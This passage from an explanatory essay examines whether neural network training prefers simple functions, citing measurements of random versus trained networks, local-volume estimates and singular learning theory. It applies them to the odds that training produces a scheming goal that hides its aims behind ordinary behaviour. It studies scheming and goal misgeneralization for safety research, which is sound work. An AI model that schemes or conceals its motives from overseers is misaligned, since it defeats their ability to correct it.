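Outputs far below the ceiling have little total probability. Dingle and colleagues show that only unusually simple inputs produce them, and few inputs are that simple. The probability of drawing any output at least Δ bits below its ceiling is at most about 2^(−Δ+1), or 0.2% for ten bits. So a random draw usually gives an output whose probability is close to its ceiling.

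But networks that pass a demanding set of tests are not typical draws. If only one random network in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ passes, all those that pass could compute functions 900 bits below their ceilings without violating the limit. The bound therefore can't determine the odds between two functions that both pass.

The complexity estimate raises another problem for applying these results to goals. Dingle and colleagues warn that the bound should fail for outputs like those of a pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose digits have no pattern that ordinary compression methods can detect. A program with a goal may be similar. "Win at Go" is a short goal, but a compression method given only a table of the program's moves might barely shorten the table. The length Hubinger counts could therefore be small while the measured complexity of the behaviour is very large.

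### The rate in a small network

Even if simple functions have larger shares, the forecast depends on how quickly a function's share falls as its complexity rises. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this in networks that read seven binary digits and answer 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. Each network had ten layers of 40 units and fewer than 16,000 parameters. The team drew the parameters at random 100 million times and estimated each function's complexity by compressing its list of 128 answers.

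When the random parameters had a fairly narrow spread, a function's share of the draws roughly halved for each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions doubles with each bit, so the draws produced functions of every complexity about equally often. Choosing evenly among all the functions would have produced a complex one almost every time.

A slightly slower fall would leave the complex functions in control. Suppose that the share of a function with complexity K is 2^(−αK), where α sets the rate. About 2^K functions have that complexity, so their combined weight is

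2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

With α = 1, the functions at each level of complexity have the same combined weight. With α = 0.9, the functions of complexity 120 together outweigh those of complexity 20 by 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1, even though each simple function is far more probable than each complex one.

The team could test the effect of this rate by widening the spread of the random parameters, which weakens the preference for simple functions. At the widest spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but most draws produced complex functions. The team then trained networks with narrow and wide spreads on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the wide spread made many more mistakes on the new inputs when the correct answers followed a simple rule, but both kinds did badly when the answers were very complex.

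This is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the networks had the same structure and training method. It also partly answers Carlsmith's doubt about the rate. In these small networks, the probability of a whole function roughly halves with each extra bit of description length when the parameters start with a narrow spread.

Developers can change that rate, though. It also depends on the type of unit. The experiments used units with a smooth, S-shaped response, but widening the spread had little effect on another common type. Networks with layers of 200 units, trained to classify images, also did worse as the spread widened, but they were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues add that much of the success of systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences that the training process adds to the one already present in random parameters.

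### Training compared with random draws

People train networks by gradient descent rather than by drawing random parameters until a set passes, and the two methods might favour different functions. Mingard and colleagues compared them in the 2020 study. They trained a network with two layers of 1,024 units, about 1.9 million parameters in all, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each training run used the same 10,000 images and continued until the network classified all of them correctly. The team then recorded the network's answers on 100 other images and treated each list of 100 answers as a function. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

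They repeated the training a million times from different random starts and counted how often each function appeared. For the comparison, drawing random parameters until a network labelled 10,000 images correctly would have taken far too long. Instead, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for random networks with infinitely wide layers.

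The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both training and the random draws. Each function's frequency in training was typically within a factor of ten of its frequency in the random draws. The trained networks got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, compared with 1.61% for the random draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other kinds of network, several variants of gradient descent and other data, including film reviews. They conclude that the main preference for functions that generalise is present before training starts.

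An error of a factor of ten is small on a scale of 10³⁰ functions, but it equals 3.3 bits, more than the dock's lead over the mailroom. If the frequencies of two functions were each off by that much in opposite directions, the odds between them would shift by 6.6 bits, nearly cancelling the 7-bit advantage of a scheming goal at entry 100 in Carlsmith's database. The experiment therefore supports forecasts about functions whose shares differ by dozens of bits much better than forecasts about functions with similar shares.

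The test images also came from the same collection as the training images. Two networks that agree on those hundred images count as computing the same function, even if they would give different outputs on other kinds of images. But goals matter most in situations unlike the training ones. In principle, the method could cover such situations if researchers chose test inputs on which two candidate goals lead to different outputs.

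In another comparison, the details of training did matter. The neural tangent kernel approximates gradient descent by assuming infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. It never produced some functions that together made up about a third of the probability in the real training runs. Mingard and colleagues had not explained this, but they suspected that the infinitely small steps were the cause.

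### One chance in a number with 360 million zeros

Counting how often each function appears doesn't work for larger networks, because no function would appear twice. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and estimate the size of the region around its parameters in which it behaves almost the same, weighted by the distribution of starting values. They call this weighted size local volume. To estimate it, they move the parameters in a random direction until the network's outputs have changed by a set amount, record the distance, and repeat this for many directions.

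For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimated the probability of randomly drawing the trained network, or one that behaves almost identically, at one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). That is about 1.2 billion bits, more than the 992 million bits needed to store each parameter with 32 bits, so it can't be the length of the network's shortest description. It measures how improbable the trained parameters would be as a random initialization. It also covers only one region of parameter space, although other regions compute the same function, such as those reached by reordering the network's units.

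The figure depends heavily on what counts as behaving almost the same. Scherlis and Belrose allowed an average change of 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits, in the model's predictions. When they varied this tolerance, the volume scaled roughly as the tolerance raised to the power of half the number of parameters. For 31 million parameters, a tolerance ten times as strict makes the description about 51 million bits longer. Much of that increase would cancel when comparing two networks of the same size, but comparing goals would require it to cancel to within a few dozen bits.

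The method did detect a large difference that was hard to see in behaviour. The researchers trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, and rewarded one of them for failing on a separate set of images. That network's measured local volume was smaller, so its description was longer, even when they measured both networks only on training images that both classified equally well.

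Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates can eventually help detect scheming. Like the bad classifier, a scheming network might give answers on ordinary inputs that hide what else it would do. But the bad classifier had to store many wrong answers, while Carlsmith estimated that a simpler goal would save at most 50 bits. The simplest version of the estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude, and one million orders of magnitude is 3.3 million bits. An improved version does better, but Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close it comes to the true volume.

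They also distinguish several claims about what training selects. The strongest is that gradient descent samples networks exactly as Bayes' rule would, in proportion to their prior probability and their fit to the data. They think this is probably false for real networks. They endorse a weaker claim, that training chooses among separate regions of good solutions in proportion to each region's size, even if it favours some points within a region over others. Their results are consistent with this weaker claim, but they say no version has yet had a decisive test.

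### What precision costs

The link between volume and description length comes from the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total message, which describes the model and then the data given the model. Writing parameters to more decimal places takes more bits, so the message should give each parameter only as precisely as the data require.

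In a neural network, some combinations of parameters need hardly any precision. If a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, only the product of the weights matters, so 2 and 3 have the same effect as 1 and 6. The good settings lie along a curve instead of around a single point. Statisticians call models with this kind of redundancy singular, and singular learning theory is the mathematics of how they learn.

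The theory measures redundancy by how quickly the region of good settings shrinks as the allowed error c gets smaller:

volume ≈ c^λ, up to a constant factor

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If two weights each had to take a definite value, dividing the allowed error by four would halve the region's width in both directions and quarter its area, so λ would be 1. When only their product matters, the region is a band along the curve of weights with the right product. The same change halves the band's width but not its length, so its area halves and λ is 1/2. In general, λ is half the number of parameters if every direction matters, and less if there is redundancy.

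With n training examples, an error of about 1/n is hard to detect. The volume of the region is then roughly n^(−λ), which corresponds to λ log₂ n bits. A model with 1,000 parameters and no redundancy has a λ of 500, so with a million examples its parameters take about 10,000 bits. If redundancy reduces λ to 50, they take about 1,000. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) makes the connection precise for neural networks by proving that a two-part code exists whose extra length depends on the local learning coefficient when there are a lot of data. The paper also relates practical methods of compressing networks to this coefficient.

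According to the formula, more data can strengthen the preference for one network over another even when both fit the training data equally well. Suppose one region of good settings has a λ of 50 and another a λ of 51. When the training set grows from a thousand examples to a million, a learner that follows Bayes' rule will favour the first, more redundant region by an extra factor of 1,000 (10 bits). The robot's tests left the odds unchanged because the two programs behaved identically. Here, each region also contains many settings with slightly different behaviour, and extra data rule out more of them in the less redundant region.

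This may let developers shift the odds between two kinds of solution, but they would have to know which kind has the lower λ. The formula does not link a low λ to either an honest goal or a scheming one. The argument also assumes that training behaves like Bayes' rule, and Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest form of that claim.

Scherlis and Belrose found a rate equal to half the number of parameters, as if there were no redundancy, whereas in other researchers' work λ always came out below half. They suspect this is because they measured any change in behaviour instead of errors on the training task, or because the distribution of starting values limits how far their regions extend. The number of bits therefore depends on whether two networks count as equivalent when they do equally well or only when they give the same outputs.

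### When the route decides

These measurements describe finished networks. But gradient descent starts from particular parameters and adjusts them, so how often training produces a function depends on how many starting points lead to it. Mingard and colleagues call this set of starting points the function's basin of attraction. It can be large even if few parameter settings compute the function, just as a small lake can collect rain from a wide area.

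Suppose that, among networks that pass in all forty buildings, mailroom functions have eight times the share of dock functions. Suppose also that a bright light makes the dock easy to recognise, so most networks learn to approach it early in training. They then deliver every parcel correctly, which leaves training no errors to correct. If 90% of starting points lead this way, the odds after training are 9 to 1 for the dock, even though random draws would make them 8 to 1 for the mailroom.

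This is path dependence. The route might also depend on the order of the examples, the size of the steps or which skill the network happens to learn first. When the route matters, counting bits in the finished programs cannot predict the result. One could adjust the lengths afterwards until they gave odds of 9 to 1 for the dock, but that would be Carlsmith's trivial simplicity, in which "short" just means "probable".

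The million training runs on handwritten digits led to the same few functions as random draws did, which is good evidence that the route training took had little effect in that case. This is much less clear for systems that developers train in stages. A language model first learns to predict text, and further training starts from that one network. Its weights are nothing like a random draw, so a function's share among random weights may be a poor guide to how often the later training would produce it. Whether a few changes to the existing network could produce the function may matter far more.

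The result can also depend on when the networks are measured. For much of training, the classifier that learned to fail on some images had a larger local volume than the ordinary one, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps. Anyone who compared the two early on would have concluded that the failing classifier had the shorter description.

Even when training is path dependent, developers can forecast its outcome by repeating it and counting how often each result occurs. Scherlis and Belrose also suggest measuring the volume of the starting points that lead to a given behaviour, instead of the volume of the finished networks that have it. That volume would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces the behaviour, but measuring it would mean measuring the training process, without needing description lengths.

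### Training that fits more than one goal

Experiments on goals have so far mostly tested which goal a network learns, without assigning lengths to the candidate goals. The best-known example is the CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues in the early 2020s. Their agents learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, unless the researchers moved the coin in a few percent of the training episodes.

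The result seems to fit path dependence and a preference for short descriptions equally well. The goal "go right" has a shorter description because it doesn't require a way to recognise coins. Moving right also brings an agent closer to its reward in every episode, so the agent can learn to do it before it has learned what a coin looks like. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which the goal with the shorter description is harder to learn early on.

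Moving the coin doesn't separate them either. A Bayesian learner would abandon "go right" after it failed in a few episodes, however short its description, and so would almost any other learner that responds to mistakes. Moving the coin also wouldn't reveal the goal of a system that could scheme.

In Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (December 2025), the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more general way to predict AI systems' motivations. They start from the premise that training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to rewarded behaviour, and use it to compare several theories of AI motivation. A system might pursue reward, have a collection of habits tied to particular situations, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each can produce behaviour that scores very well, so selecting on behaviour alone doesn't determine which one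 a system ends up with.

When tests cannot settle which goal a program has, description length is one candidate for choosing between the possibilities. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release, depending on the motive. It also concedes that the model omits an important influence, since a system may revise its motives by reflecting on them. If so, even a perfect forecast of the system's goal at the end of training could be wrong about the goal it later acts on.

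In the Alignment Forum discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one participant argued that the tie has high stakes. A system that only wants whatever gets it selected would probably behave much the same after release, and its unwanted preferences would probably be limited in scope, whereas a misaligned schemer is close to the worst case. A reply suggested thinking more about the prior and called for more experiments. *From personas to intentions* similarly argues that new tools are needed because training can improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its underlying motives.

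Neither the measurements of random and trained networks described above nor the coin experiment compares the number of bits in a goal with how often training produces it. Mingard's teams studied lists of answers, Scherlis and Belrose studied regions of parameters, and Langosco's team studied what the agents did when the coin moved.

Researchers could test whether trained networks follow description length by comparing two simple goals that lead to the same behaviour in training. They would fix the goals' lengths before looking at any results, train a thousand networks from different random starts, and put each network in a situation where the goals lead to different behaviour. If one goal is three bits shorter and each bit halves the probability, about 889 of the networks should have the shorter goal. If it takes 50 bits to halve the probability, the number should be about 510, which is easy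 to distinguish from 889.

The researchers would need to test many pairs of goals, because something peculiar to the network could favour one goal in any single pair, as the physics of bonds did for the RNA shapes. They could then check whether the odds of the shorter goal double with each extra bit of difference in length. They could also vary which goal is easier to learn early in training, to separate the effect of length from that of the path training takes.

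The experiment would work only for small gaps. At ten bits, about one network in a thousand should have the longer goal, so researchers would need many thousands of runs to measure the rate well. At Carlsmith's ceiling of 50 bits, they would need about 10¹⁵ runs to expect even one network with the longer goal. They could estimate odds of that size only by extrapolating from smaller gaps.
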